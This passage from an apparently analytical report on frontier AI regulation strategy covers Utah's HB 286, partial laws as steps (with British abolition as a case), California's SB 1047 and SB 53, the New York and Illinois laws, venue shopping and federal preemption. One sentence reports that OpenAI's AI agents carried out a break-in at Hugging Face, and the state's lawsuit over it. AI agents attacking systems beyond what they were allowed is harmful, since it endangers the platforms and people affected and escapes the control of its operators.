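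Leicht complained in 2025 that AI safety was associated with Democrats closely enough for Republicans to attack it, but not closely enough for Democrats to make it a priority. The second part changed with the 2026 elections, in which many Democrats campaigned against the AI industry and the party won both chambers of Congress. Sixteen days after the elections, Representative Lori Trahan published an outline of the FRONTIER Act, which would let stricter state laws stand. Partisanship may therefore have helped regulation by making one party willing to spend time on it.

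The elections are weaker evidence that voters want frontier rules. Other issues also helped Democrats, and their attacks on the industry were often about data centres. A party can also lose interest in an issue once it has won. Most importantly, the Senate's 60-vote rule and Trump's veto mean Democrats cannot pass a frontier law alone. A campaign that presents regulation as a defeat for Trump's allies could make it harder for Democrats to get the Republican votes they need.

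Trump's revocation of Biden's AI order in January 2025 shows the danger of relying on one party, and Heninger found the same pattern of reversals in environmental policy. Campaigners can reduce the risk by letting different politicians make different arguments for the same measure. A Democrat can talk about the power of technology companies, while a Republican talks about children or foreign theft of models. This is honest as long as the bill does what each of them says it does. The approach also answers part of Leicht's objection, because a conservative who has always worried about children online does not need to explain a change in language.

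### Utah's HB 286

In 2026 Utah considered a frontier AI bill, HB 286, that avoided most of the usual partisan triggers. Its sponsor, Doug Fiefia, was a Republican and former Google sales manager, and his party held a large majority in the legislature. The bill relied mainly on disclosure. It would have required large developers to publish a safety plan and report safety incidents to a state office within 15 days. Those with a chatbot that had at least a million monthly users and that minors could foreseeably use would also have had to publish a plan to protect children. The bill would have given whistleblowers a right to sue.

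A Utah House committee approved the bill without dissent. On 12 February the White House wrote to Utah Senate Majority Leader Kirk Cullimore that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". Broadband Breakfast reports that the bill then died in the Senate.

The letter divided Republicans among themselves, with national Republicans wanting a single light-touch standard and state Republicans wanting to regulate. The child-safety provisions in HB 286 did not protect it, even though the White House supported some child-safety measures, because the bill also placed duties on frontier developers. Fiefia could perhaps have saved the child-protection plan by dropping the rest, but he would have lost the part that catastrophic-risk advocates wanted most.

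HB 286 therefore suggests that a good frame and a Republican sponsor are not enough. Jacobson and colleagues' triggers help explain how legislators from different parties come to disagree, but they are less useful for explaining what happens when a party's own president opposes a bill. Campaigners then have to make supporting the bill less risky for the president's allies, or find enough votes without them.

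Republican voters did not punish Fiefia for defying the White House. The Contentious Politics of AI Network reports that campaigners put up billboards in Utah attacking the White House's intervention. In June, Fiefia beat a sitting Republican state senator, Dan McCay, in the primary by 69.5% to 30.5%. Other issues may have decided the race, so the result does not show that his AI bill won him votes. But it gives other Republican legislators some evidence that they can support frontier rules against the president's wishes and keep their careers.

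## Partial laws as steps towards stronger ones

A coalition that lacks the votes for the law it wants can often get a partial one and hope to strengthen it later. Utah's Doug Fiefia could perhaps have saved half of his bill this way. Whether a coalition should accept a partial law depends mainly on how that law would affect the chances of passing a stronger one.

### The argument for accepting less

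The case for partial laws has three premises:

1. A weaker measure can pass when a stronger one cannot, because it asks less of the pivotal voter.
2. Once in force, it builds official capacity, evidence or supporters.
3. These make the next measure easier to pass.

The political scientist Charles Lindblom defended making policy in small steps in *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959). He argued that officials cannot compare every possible policy against every value, so they compare a few options that differ slightly from current policy. People with different aims can often agree on one of these options, and they can correct it if it turns out badly. Lindblom later argued that a rapid series of small changes can transform a policy faster than rare attempts at large changes.

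Yehezkel Dror replied in 1964 that this method works only where current policy is broadly satisfactory and the problem changes slowly. Frontier AI changes quickly, and nobody could correct a mistake that led to a permanent loss of control.

In *Small Wins* (1984), the psychologist Karl Weick gave a different reason for taking small steps. People who face an enormous problem tend to feel helpless and think less clearly. A small win is a complete, concrete result of moderate importance, and a series of them can attract allies and discourage opponents. In one of his examples, gay activists persuaded the Library of Congress to stop classifying books on gay liberation under abnormal sexual relations.

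Research on climate policy explains how one law can lead to a stricter one. Jonas Meckling and colleagues argued in *Winning Coalitions for Climate Policy* (2015) that governments should usually support clean energy before they tax carbon, because subsidies create companies and workers who profit from clean energy and then lobby for stricter climate laws. In 2010, for example, clean-energy companies helped defeat a ballot measure that would have suspended California's climate law.

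Michael Pahle and colleagues extended this idea in *Sequencing to Ratchet Up Climate Policy Stringency* (2018), identifying four barriers to stricter policy, which are its cost, the groups that would lose from it, weak public institutions, and the fear that other countries would not act. An early policy helps if it lowers one of these barriers. German subsidies, for instance, helped make solar panels cheaper, which reduced the cost of later climate targets. On this view, a coalition proposing a weak law should be able to say which barrier it will lower.

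### The argument against

Opponents of partial laws start from the same weak measure but expect different effects:

1. It relieves public pressure, because voters and legislators think they have dealt with the problem.
2. It lends the industry legitimacy, because companies can say that they obey the law.
3. It fixes a low standard, which later proposals then have to displace.

In Krehbiel's model of Congress, a modest law can satisfy the pivotal voter and so block a stricter one. Supporters of partial laws therefore have to show that the first law will change what pivotal voters want.

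The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026) shows how the second premise could hold. As introduced, the bill would have made disclosure a legal defence by protecting a frontier developer from liability for critical harms if it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

Evidence from other movements is mixed on whether partial reforms hinder stronger ones. Sentience Institute, a research group that studies past social movements for lessons on animal advocacy, cites the Model Penal Code. The code's drafters seem to have wanted to challenge the death penalty, but states used it to write new death-penalty laws that complied with court rulings. The institute also found cases in which partial reforms did not prevent more radical ones. Its comparison covers only a few movements and relies partly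 on its own scoring, so it cannot show which result is more common.

The weaker a partial law is, the less it has to reduce the chance of a full law before a coalition does better to refuse it. Suppose a full law is worth 100 points to a coalition, which has a 25% chance of getting it later if it refuses a partial law now. Refusing is then worth 25 points on average. A partial law worth 30 points is better even if it rules out a full one. But if a partial law is worth only 5 points and cuts the later chance to 20%, accepting it is worth 24 points on average (5, plus 20% of the remaining 95), slightly less than refusing.

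### The British slave trade

The British campaign against slavery used several partial measures over 50 years, with different results. In 1788 Parliament limited how many captives a ship could carry for its size. Some abolitionists feared that the limit would make the trade look acceptable. In 1792 the House of Commons voted to end the trade, but only after Henry Dundas, the home secretary, had inserted the word "gradually", and the House of Lords did not pass even this weaker version. British ships carried roughly half a million more Africans into slavery before Parliament abolished the trade in 1807. Dundas's defenders argue that the Lords would have rejected immediate abolition anyway. They may be right, but the compromise produced no law for campaigners to build on.

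James Stephen, a maritime lawyer, found a better first step. Britain was at war with France, and he proposed to stop British subjects from supplying slaves to foreign colonies or territories Britain had captured. Members of Parliament could support this as a war measure. Planters in the older British colonies also had little reason to want competitors to get more labour. William Wilberforce, who led the campaign in Parliament, deliberately said little in the debates. The Foreign Slave Trade Act passed the Commons in 1806 by 35 votes to 13 and the Lords by 43 to 18. By contemporary estimates, it ended about two-thirds of the British trade.

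The 1806 act left slave merchants with a much smaller business to defend and separated their interests from the planters'. The Lords, where earlier bills had stalled, had also now voted against part of the trade. In 1807 the Lords voted for full abolition by 100 to 34 and the Commons by 283 to 16, although the Commons had rejected it by 77 to 70 two years before. A change of government also helped. The prime minister, William Pitt, had died in January 1806, and both leading figures in the new government, Lord Grenville and Charles James Fox, wanted abolition.

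The 1807 act banned the slave trade but freed nobody who was already enslaved. Abolitionists had reassured Parliament that they were not seeking immediate emancipation, and many hoped that owners who could no longer buy replacements would treat people better. To detect smuggling after the ban, they pressed for official registers of enslaved people, which the colonies introduced between 1812 and about 1820. Thomas Fowell Buxton, who succeeded Wilberforce as leader, used the registers as evidence against slavery itself, showing that the enslaved population of the sugar colonies was shrinking.

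The next partial measure mostly caused delay. When Buxton proposed gradual emancipation in 1823, the government instead put forward resolutions to improve the treatment of enslaved people and left colonial assemblies dominated by slave owners to carry them out. The assemblies largely refused. Parliament did not abolish slavery until 1833, after a large uprising in Jamaica and an electoral reform that had removed many of slavery's defenders from the Commons.

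Even then, owners received £20 million, about 40% of the government's annual spending, while the roughly 800,000 people they had enslaved received nothing. The payment secured the owners' acquiescence, but the government did not finish repaying the money it had borrowed to fund it until 2015. The act also made most field workers continue as unpaid "apprentices" to their former owners for up to six years, but protests ended the system early, in 1838.

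Enslaved people suffered most from the delay. The historian Barry Higman estimated that their number in the British Caribbean fell from about 775,000 in 1807 to 665,000 in 1834, mainly because deaths outnumbered births on sugar plantations. It is hard to say how much sooner freedom would have come if abolitionists had demanded it from the start. The 1806 act is good evidence that a partial law can help, because it took business away from its opponents and the government could enforce it at British ports. The 1823 resolutions, by contrast, relied on slave owners to restrain themselves.

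### From SB 1047 to SB 53

Frontier AI law in the American states began with a strong bill that failed. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), or SB 1047, would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent critical harms, such as a cyberattack causing mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. They would have needed the ability to shut a model down completely before training it, and could not have released one that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Operators of large computing clusters would have had to check who their customers were, and a nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved yearly updates to the computing threshold.

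Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that regulating only the largest models could give the public a "false sense of security", since smaller ones might prove as dangerous. He also said the bill lacked a basis in empirical evidence and ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting. But he rejected the view that California should wait for a catastrophe, and promised to work with the legislature on another approach.

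He then appointed an expert group led by Fei-Fei Li, Jennifer Tour Chayes and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar. In its final report, in June 2025, the group found growing evidence of severe risks and recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protections, but did not endorse a particular bill. Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, used the group's recommendations in SB 53. The new bill's sponsors told legislators that it required little more of large developers than they were already doing voluntarily.

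The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025) lists 48 supporters, including unions, the California Democratic Party and many safety groups. Eight business and technology associations opposed the bill, but the Assembly passed it by 45 votes to 7 and Newsom signed it. The expert report had given him a reason to sign, although he had vetoed a bill by the same senator a year earlier.

SB 53 did not meet Newsom's main objection. It kept the threshold of 10^26 operations and applied most of its duties only to developers with revenues above $500 million, so it covered fewer companies than a computing threshold alone would have. The text of the law, in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), states that smaller companies' models may become dangerous and require further legislation. Newsom's decision to sign the bill suggests that he cared less about which companies it covered than about what they had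 to do.

SB 53 also lost a way to be strengthened without new legislation. SB 1047 would have let a state agency update its definitions by regulation, and an earlier version of SB 53 gave a similar power to the attorney general. Under the final law, the Department of Technology can only send the legislature recommended changes each year.

### New York and Illinois

New York followed a similar path. In June 2025 its legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that banned the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after legislators agreed to rewrite it largely on California's model and cut the penalties by 90%.

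The original New York bill was narrower than California's law in one respect. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* points out that the bill covered only harms that were a probable consequence of the developer's activities and that the developer could not reasonably have prevented. California's definition of catastrophic risk has no such limits, and Illinois later copied that definition.

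Illinois adopted an independent audit requirement that California had dropped. The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor may have no financial interest in the developer, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The developer must publish the audit report but may redact material such as trade secrets and security information.

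Supporters made concessions to get the bill through. *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* (Schweikert, 2026) reports that amendments delayed it from 2027 to 2028, clarified the auditors' qualifications and ruled out private lawsuits. The Senate passed it by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0.

The table compares the four measures. The New York thresholds and reporting deadline come from *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

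| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (2025) | RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois law (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10^26 operations and over $100 million in training costs | 10^26 operations, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue | As SB 53, plus over $100 million in computing costs | As SB 53 |
| Main duties | Reasonable care, ability to shut down, no release at unreasonable risk | Publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report on each new model | Similar to SB 53 | Similar to SB 53 |
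| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Audits | Annual, from 2026 | None | No annual audit | Annual, from 2028 |
| Liability | Attorney general could seek damages, including punitive damages | No new liability for harm | No new liability for harm | No new liability for harm |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
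| Supporters | Safety groups, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA | Safety groups, unions, Anthropic | Safety groups; OpenAI and Anthropic backed the amended law | Secure AI Project, OpenAI, Anthropic |
| Opponents | OpenAI and much of Silicon Valley, open-source academics | California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and six other associations | Leading the Future, until the amendments | TechNet objected to the audits; the Trump administration opposes such state laws |

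Accounts of the New York law differ on audits. Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, reports that New York requires a single audit when a developer first qualifies, while Levi and colleagues treat independent audits as unique to Illinois.

### Did the laws become stronger or only spread?

The Illinois law is stronger than SB 53 because it adds audits, shortens the reporting deadline from 15 days to three and triples the maximum penalty for repeat violations. It is still much weaker than SB 1047. No state has enacted that bill's ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models, its requirement that developers be able to shut a model down or the power to claim damages.

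The penalties are hard to compare because they apply in different circumstances. For a model that cost $200 million to train, SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty of $20 million for a first violation and $60 million for a subsequent one, but only if the violation had caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The later laws can penalise a developer for failing to publish a document, even if no harm has occurred. But a $3 million penalty is only 0.6% of revenue for the smallest company they treat as large, and a far smaller share for the leading developers.

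The Illinois audit is also weaker than the one in SB 1047. California's auditors would have followed state regulations and checked whether a developer had met the bill's safety duties, including reasonable care. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains that Illinois auditors will check each company against its own standards. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, who helped to shape the Illinois law, told Dougherty that a company could follow its framework fully and still release a risky model. A developer might even promise less so that it has fewer commitments to break, though it would have to publish and justify any material change.

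TechNet, a technology trade association, objected that auditors would have to make subjective judgements without national standards. Matt Schruers of the CCIA makes a similar objection to audits in general. The law requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards, but there are few accepted ways to audit the safety of a frontier model.

OpenAI's change of position is the most encouraging evidence for supporters of partial laws. It opposed SB 1047 (Gluck, 2024, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*) but endorsed the Illinois bill, including its audit requirement. On the day the Illinois House voted, OpenAI published a governance framework designed to fit the three states' laws, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. Operating under SB 53 may have made further rules seem less threatening. But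 the Illinois law requires far less than SB 1047 would have, so OpenAI may simply have found its terms acceptable.

California and New York had supplied a text that Illinois legislators could adopt quickly, but newer dangers gave them a reason to add to it. Daniel Didech, the House sponsor, justified the bill by pointing to an AI-assisted attack on a water utility and to Anthropic's Mythos model, whose hacking abilities had alarmed the company. His working group also found firms able to perform the audits.

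Passing the same law in more states has some value even if its terms get no stronger. Legislators estimated that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market, and a developer that changes its practices for them will probably do so everywhere. But industry lobbyists had urged Illinois to help create a common national standard (Schweikert, 2026, *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*). As more states adopt the same text, companies can more easily object to any state that goes further.

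### AI Now's objection

The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, warns that weak regulation can be as harmful as none if it legitimises what companies already do. Its example is a federal law that requires basic disclosure and stops states from adding stricter rules. The institute would prefer outright bans on the worst abuses, testing before release, limits on data collection and stronger competition law.

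SB 53 is open to part of this criticism, since it mostly made existing industry practice compulsory. Its supporters can reply that developers now face a penalty if they abandon that practice. They can also point to Illinois, which adopted audits less than a year after California passed a law without them. SB 53 did not satisfy every legislator or close the issue.

That reply works only because California could not bind Illinois. A federal law with the same terms and ceiling preemption would have prevented the Illinois audits, so AI Now's example is much more dangerous than a weak state law. The state laws also lack the liability shield in the rival Illinois bill. The enacted Illinois law explicitly preserves existing rights and remedies, so publishing a framework does not excuse a developer that harms someone.

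AI Now's claim is harder to judge when applied to public pressure. If SB 53 had not passed, California might have enacted a stronger law in 2026, or Newsom might have vetoed that bill too. He had already vetoed the strong version once, and Hochul had weakened New York's bill, so it seems unlikely that refusing a partial law would soon have led to a better one in either state. By the earlier calculation, the coalition gave up a small chance of a full law, so even a modest partial law was probably worth taking.

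### What makes a partial law a step

A partial law is more likely to lead to a stronger one if it leaves someone free to tighten it. Illinois's law, like California's, provides only for official recommendations, the first due in 2029, so each improvement will need a new vote. Other states can still go further, but Congress could take that freedom away.

The law should also create groups that gain from the next step, as clean-energy subsidies did. Disclosure creates few such groups, but compulsory audits create a profession that benefits from more auditing and knows where companies fall short. Auditors may be timid allies, however, unless a public body assigns them to developers, as Anthropic's June framework suggested.

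Evidence helps only if it reaches people who can use it. Buxton could quote the slave registers in Parliament. California's yearly incident summaries will not name developers, so readers may not know which one had a problem. The Illinois audit reports will name the company and describe how it failed to comply with the law, so they will be more useful to campaigners unless they are too heavily redacted.

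Campaigners also have to keep asking for more. Sentience Institute advises movements not to present a partial reform as the solution, because supporters who believe that may stop campaigning. Wisor called the Illinois law a huge step forward but immediately said the next step was to have outsiders judge whether a model is ready for release.

Finally, the wait for the next law must be tolerable. This condition is hardest to meet for frontier AI, because developers can release several generations of models while a legislature prepares one amendment. A coalition can shorten the wait by writing the next step into the first law and setting a date for it. Illinois did this in 2026, when it passed an audit requirement that takes effect in 2028. Developers that want to avoid the audits now have to get the law changed, whereas in California they only had to keep an audit clause out of the bill.

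## Choosing where to seek rules, and federal preemption of state law

California's legislators left audits out of their frontier AI law in 2025, and Illinois legislators required them a year later. Both campaigners and their opponents can exploit such differences through venue shopping, which means looking for the institution most likely to give them the rules they want. Opponents of state rules have mostly tried to move the decision to the federal government, where a single law could override state laws.

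### Why a coalition can lose in one venue and win in another

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones set out the theory in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993). They argued that a small group of officials and companies can control a policy for years while everyone else regards it as technical or plainly beneficial. Opponents can break that control by changing how people see the issue and by taking it to an institution outside the group. In one of their main examples, a friendly congressional committee and a friendly agency oversaw the American nuclear power industry in the 1950s. Critics later raised safety in licensing hearings, courts and state governments, and each fight drew in new participants.

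Venues differ in who decides, which arguments count and how many people can block a decision. A federal AI bill needs 60 Senate votes and, in practice, President Trump's signature. A judge can act without a vote but has to find that someone broke an existing law. Campaigners with good evidence of harm but little support in Congress may therefore do better in court, while those who fear a harm that has not happened yet usually need a legislature.

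*Venue Shopping, Political Strategy, and Policy Change* (Pralle 2003), a study of Canadian forest campaigners, found that venue shopping can be more experimental and less calculated than earlier research had suggested. Groups also choose venues that suit their own needs and identity, so an organisation full of lawyers may sue even where lobbying would work better.

### A court victory that backfired

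Groups that lose in one venue may try another. In 1985 the small town of Casey, Wisconsin, began requiring permits for pesticide use. Opponents sued, arguing that federal pesticide law preempted local rules, and won in the state courts. In June 1991 the US Supreme Court sided with the town. The ruling seemed to free every American locality to regulate pesticides.

A month later, 180 companies and organisations formed a coalition to stop that from happening, as Pralle recounts in *Timing and Sequence in Agenda Setting and Policy Change*. They asked state legislatures to forbid local pesticide rules. Twenty passed such bans in 1992 and 1993, and 41 states eventually had some version. Lobbyists preferred state capitals because they already knew the legislators, and because a town could pass a rule in two or three weeks, before the industry could respond. Environmental groups could not fight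 in every state at once, and they had no national alliance on lawn pesticides until 2004.

Canada's Supreme Court also upheld local powers, but not until 2001, when the Canadian campaign was well under way and faced a weaker industry. By spring 2005 more than 70 Canadian municipalities had banned or severely restricted the cosmetic use of lawn pesticides. Pralle attributes the difference mainly to when each country's court ruled and how well each side had organised by then. Two countries are too few to rule out other explanations, such as the power of American farm groups, which joined the fight because they feared rules on agriculture would come next. Even so, the American campaigners had no plan for defending what they had won.

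### How one jurisdiction's rules spread

A coalition that wins in one place may change practice elsewhere. In *Trading Up* (1995), the political scientist David Vogel described a "California effect", in which strict rules in a large, rich market lead its trading partners to tighten their own. German car makers, for example, supported strict European emissions limits because they already built cleaner cars for American buyers and so had less to fear from the limits than some of their rivals did.

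The effect depends on a market too valuable for companies to abandon. The rule must also apply to products sold there, wherever they are made, because a rule on factories gives companies a reason to build elsewhere. Finally, some producers must gain if other governments adopt the same rule, usually because they have already paid to comply and their competitors have not.

The legal scholar Anu Bradford argues that companies often follow EU rules worldwide because that is cheaper than following two sets. This "Brussels effect" does not require other governments to act. She lists five conditions for it: a large market, officials able to enforce the rules, rules stricter than those elsewhere, a regulated target that cannot easily move away, and a product that is hard to vary from place to place.

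The last condition matters most for AI. If applying EU rules worldwide would cost a developer $30 million a year, while a separate European model would cost $100 million, the developer would sell the same model everywhere. But if it could comply by switching off one feature for European users at a cost of $1 million, people elsewhere would gain nothing from the rules. In practice, a published safety framework is available to everyone, and a model made safer during training is safer for all its users. But developers can also delay or withhold products, as Meta did in 2024 when it kept some of its models out of the EU.

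State AI laws have also spread through copying, without market pressure. Some of the transparency provisions in the June draft of the federal frontier bill came almost word for word from California's SB 53 (Bullock 2026, *Congress Should Do Something*).

### Tobacco control before 2009

American campaigners against smoking made slow progress in Congress and did better in city councils and courts. In January 1964 the surgeon general reported that smoking caused lung cancer in men. The Federal Trade Commission then moved to require health warnings on packs and in advertisements. Congress passed a milder law in 1965. It required every pack to carry a warning that smoking "may be hazardous to your health", barred states and federal agencies from requiring any other health warning on packs, and kept compulsory warnings out of advertisements for about four years.

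Cigarette companies preferred this label to a stronger federal warning or a different one in each state. The label also helped them argue in court that smokers knew the risk. As the temporary limit on advertising rules neared its end, regulators prepared stricter rules. In 1970 Congress banned cigarette advertisements on radio and television. It also replaced the temporary restriction on states with a broader, permanent one that barred them from regulating other cigarette advertising on health grounds.

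These laws did not cover where people could smoke. Californian campaigners tried to restrict smoking in public places through statewide ballot measures in 1978 and 1980, but both measures lost after tobacco companies spent heavily against them. The campaigners then turned to cities. San Francisco passed rules on smoking at work in 1983, and its voters narrowly upheld them despite another industry campaign. Many other cities followed.

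Victor Crawford, a former tobacco lobbyist, said in 1995 that tobacco companies could never win at the local level, because local officials listened to campaigners who were their friends and neighbours. The companies therefore tried to get states to override local rules, and often succeeded. In California, Philip Morris sponsored a 1994 ballot measure, Proposition 188, that would have replaced local rules with a weaker statewide one. About 71% of voters rejected it after opponents publicised the company's role.

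Courts became useful to tobacco-control advocates once states began to sue. For four decades tobacco companies had defeated almost every smoker who sued them, usually by arguing that smokers had chosen the risk. In 1994 Mississippi's attorney general, Mike Moore, sued to recover what the state had spent treating sick smokers. That defence worked less well against a state, which had not chosen to smoke, and a state could afford a longer lawsuit than a smoker could. Other states followed, and their suits forced the companies to hand over damaging internal documents.

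In 1997 the tobacco companies and the states agreed on a settlement that needed an act of Congress. A Senate bill based on it failed in June 1998, three votes short of the 60 needed to end debate. That November the four largest companies settled directly with 46 states. They agreed to pay about $206 billion over 25 years and to stop using billboards and cartoon characters in their advertising. Baumgartner and Jones later argued that the settlement would not have occurred as it did without multiple venues.

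The settlement was a limited substitute for a law. It gave no agency power over cigarettes, most states spent little of the money on preventing smoking, and the payments fell if cigarette sales fell, which gave states a financial interest in the industry's survival. The 1965 law was an even worse compromise for campaigners, because it put only one weak warning sentence on the pack and barred states from requiring a stronger one.

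### California's right to stricter car standards

Congress dealt with car pollution differently. In 1967 car makers wanted one national standard for exhaust emissions, but California already had its own and persuaded Congress to let it keep setting stricter ones with federal permission. Since 1977 other states have been able to copy California's standards, but not to write their own. Manufacturers therefore face at most two sets of rules, and California can still try stricter ones. When Congress tightened the national limits in 1990, it drew on California's.

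This arrangement is weak because the federal government can refuse permission. The first Trump administration withdrew part of California's permission in 2019, and the Biden administration restored it in 2022. In 2025 Congress revoked permission for three more of the state's rules, and California sued.

### Where AI campaigners have gone

American AI campaigners have had the most success in state legislatures, even where industry has fought them. In Connecticut, broad AI bills passed the state Senate in 2024 and 2025 but stalled in the House while Governor Ned Lamont resisted them. In 2026 legislators passed another broad AI bill, SB 5. The CCIA, a technology trade association, opposed it at a March hearing and asked Lamont for a veto in May, but he signed it, Broadband Breakfast reports. The November elections may help campaigners in other states. Democrats took full control of six more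 state governments and won attorney general offices in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas, according to Lau and colleagues.

Attorneys general matter because they can sue under existing law. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over its AI agents' break-in that July at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state calls the attack a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the *Los Angeles Times* reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026).

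Four days earlier, Public Citizen and other nonprofits had sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models. *Claims Journal*'s *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' warnings about the danger to humanity.

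California's suit looks easier to win than the nonprofits' because it concerns an attack that has already happened, while the nonprofits are asking a judge to stop a whole industry over possible future harms. Since 2004, private plaintiffs suing under California's main unfair-competition law, unlike the attorney general, must also have lost money or property, although the state's Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an organisation can count resources it diverted to fight the practice. Even a losing suit can help campaigners if it gets far enough to force companies to disclose internal documents, as the tobacco cases did.

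The executive branch can act faster than a court or legislature, but the next president can reverse what it does, as Trump did with Biden's AI order. Bullock expects improvised decisions, like the export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, to become the normal way of handling dangerous models unless Congress passes a law.

### How general-purpose models entered the EU's AI Act

Campaigners could also seek rules in the EU, where neither the US Senate nor the president could block them. The European Commission's original proposal, in April 2021, regulated AI by intended use, such as screening job applicants. This approach fitted general-purpose models badly because their makers do not choose a single use. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risk, was among those who asked for the law to cover such models.

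The EU's member governments added some provisions on general-purpose AI to their version of the AI Act in December 2022, days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The European Parliament went further in June 2023, voting 499 to 28 for a text with separate requirements for foundation models, the large models on which companies build other products.

That November, France, Germany and Italy tried to replace binding duties on these models with codes of conduct. France and Germany each had a promising developer to protect, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. Blocking a law in the Council of the EU, where the governments vote, requires at least four countries with 35% of the EU's population. These three had about 47%, but they needed a fourth country. Parliament's negotiators refused to leave the models to self-regulation, and in December the two sides agreed on a compromise.

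Developers of general-purpose models had to document them and publish a summary of their training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. Those whose models posed "systemic risk" also had to test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The law presumes such risk when a model's training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the usual American threshold. All 27 governments approved the final text in February 2024. The duties began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine developers a year later.

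The episode fits Baumgartner and Jones's theory well because ChatGPT changed how politicians saw general-purpose AI, and supporters of binding rules could turn to a second institution when three powerful governments resisted. It also shows that a company can lose even with its own government's support if that government cannot block the law alone.

### One state rule under a ceiling and a floor

Opponents of state AI rules cannot easily defeat them in 50 legislatures, but they can ask Congress to preempt them. The form of preemption determines what happens to a rule that a coalition has already won.

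Illinois requires large frontier developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. Suppose Congress set a national deadline of 15 days, and a developer discovered an incident at noon on 1 March. Under ceiling preemption, neither Illinois nor any other state could enforce a shorter deadline unless Congress changed the law, so the developer could wait until 16 March. Under floor preemption, the developer would have to report to Illinois by noon on 4 March and to the federal government by 16 March. The federal deadline would override a state deadline of 30 days.

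### The industry's case and the states' reply

Companies argue that a federal floor would leave much of the current patchwork of state laws in place, because they would still have to follow every stricter state rule. Matt Schruers, the CCIA's president, also worries that states will define AI products differently, so companies won't be able to tell which laws cover them. Nathan Leamer of Build American AI, a group affiliated with Leading the Future, told Semafor's *Debatable* that about 1,200 state proposals and laws would force startups to deal with 50 interpretations of AI governance.

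Most of the bills in that count never became law, and few concern frontier models. The frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois share much of their text, and a developer can usually satisfy them all by following the strictest. The patchwork argument is stronger where two states make incompatible demands, but ordinary preemption already addresses some of those conflicts. Keith reports that Alan Butler of the privacy group EPIC, speaking on a panel with Schruers, said a strong federal law could set a common standard and leave courts to resolve direct conflicts with state law.

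State legislators reply that they acted because Congress did not. Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican, calls states "laboratories of democracy" whose experiments Congress can learn from. Some Republicans in Congress agree. Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming said in late 2025 that there should be a national standard but states should be free to go further. She is leaving the Senate in January 2027.

A better argument for federal rules is that states may lack the capacity to write and enforce good ones. Bullock points out that Illinois's law gives no agency explicit power to write detailed rules for auditors, so the state may be unable to stop them from competing to be lenient. He saw the same danger in Anthropic's draft. He thinks the Commerce Department could set and enforce proper standards, while no state agency has comparable experience running complex national programmes. This is a good reason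 for Congress to create a federal regulator, but Congress could do so without stopping states from adding their own rules.

### The executive order and the White House framework

Supporters of preemption lost the 99 to 1 Senate vote in July 2025, and that winter House Republicans failed to attach a ban on state AI rules to the annual defence bill. Trump then tried to act without Congress by signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order directed the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and it made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. Lau and colleagues report that David Sacks, then the president's AI adviser, said the administration would not target state laws on children's online safety.

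Canceling a state law takes an act of Congress, a valid rule from an agency that Congress has given that power, or a court ruling that the state law conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. An executive order alone cannot do it. On 1 July 2026 the FTC voted to seek comments on a proposed statement that a law like Colorado's AI Act was invalid to the extent it conflicted with federal regulation. EPIC replied that the FTC had no power to preempt state law.

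Pressure can still work without legal authority. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department challenged Colorado's law in court, and the state replaced it with a weaker one before any judge ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast. Colorado had already delayed the law once, so the suits may only have sped up the state's retreat. But they required little of the administration, which didn't need a court to accept its legal theory.

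The White House's framework of March 2026 asked Congress to preempt state AI laws, which the president lacked the authority to do himself. Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* explains that the framework would end state regulation of AI development on the grounds that development is "inherently interstate". It would also bar states from penalising a developer for someone else's unlawful use of its model. That clause could matter more than the ban on development rules. If a criminal used a chatbot to plan an attack, the victims' state could prosecute the criminal but might have no way to penalise a developer that had ignored warnings. The clause would be harder to use against California's suit against OpenAI, because that suit concerns what the company's own agents did.

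### The June discussion draft

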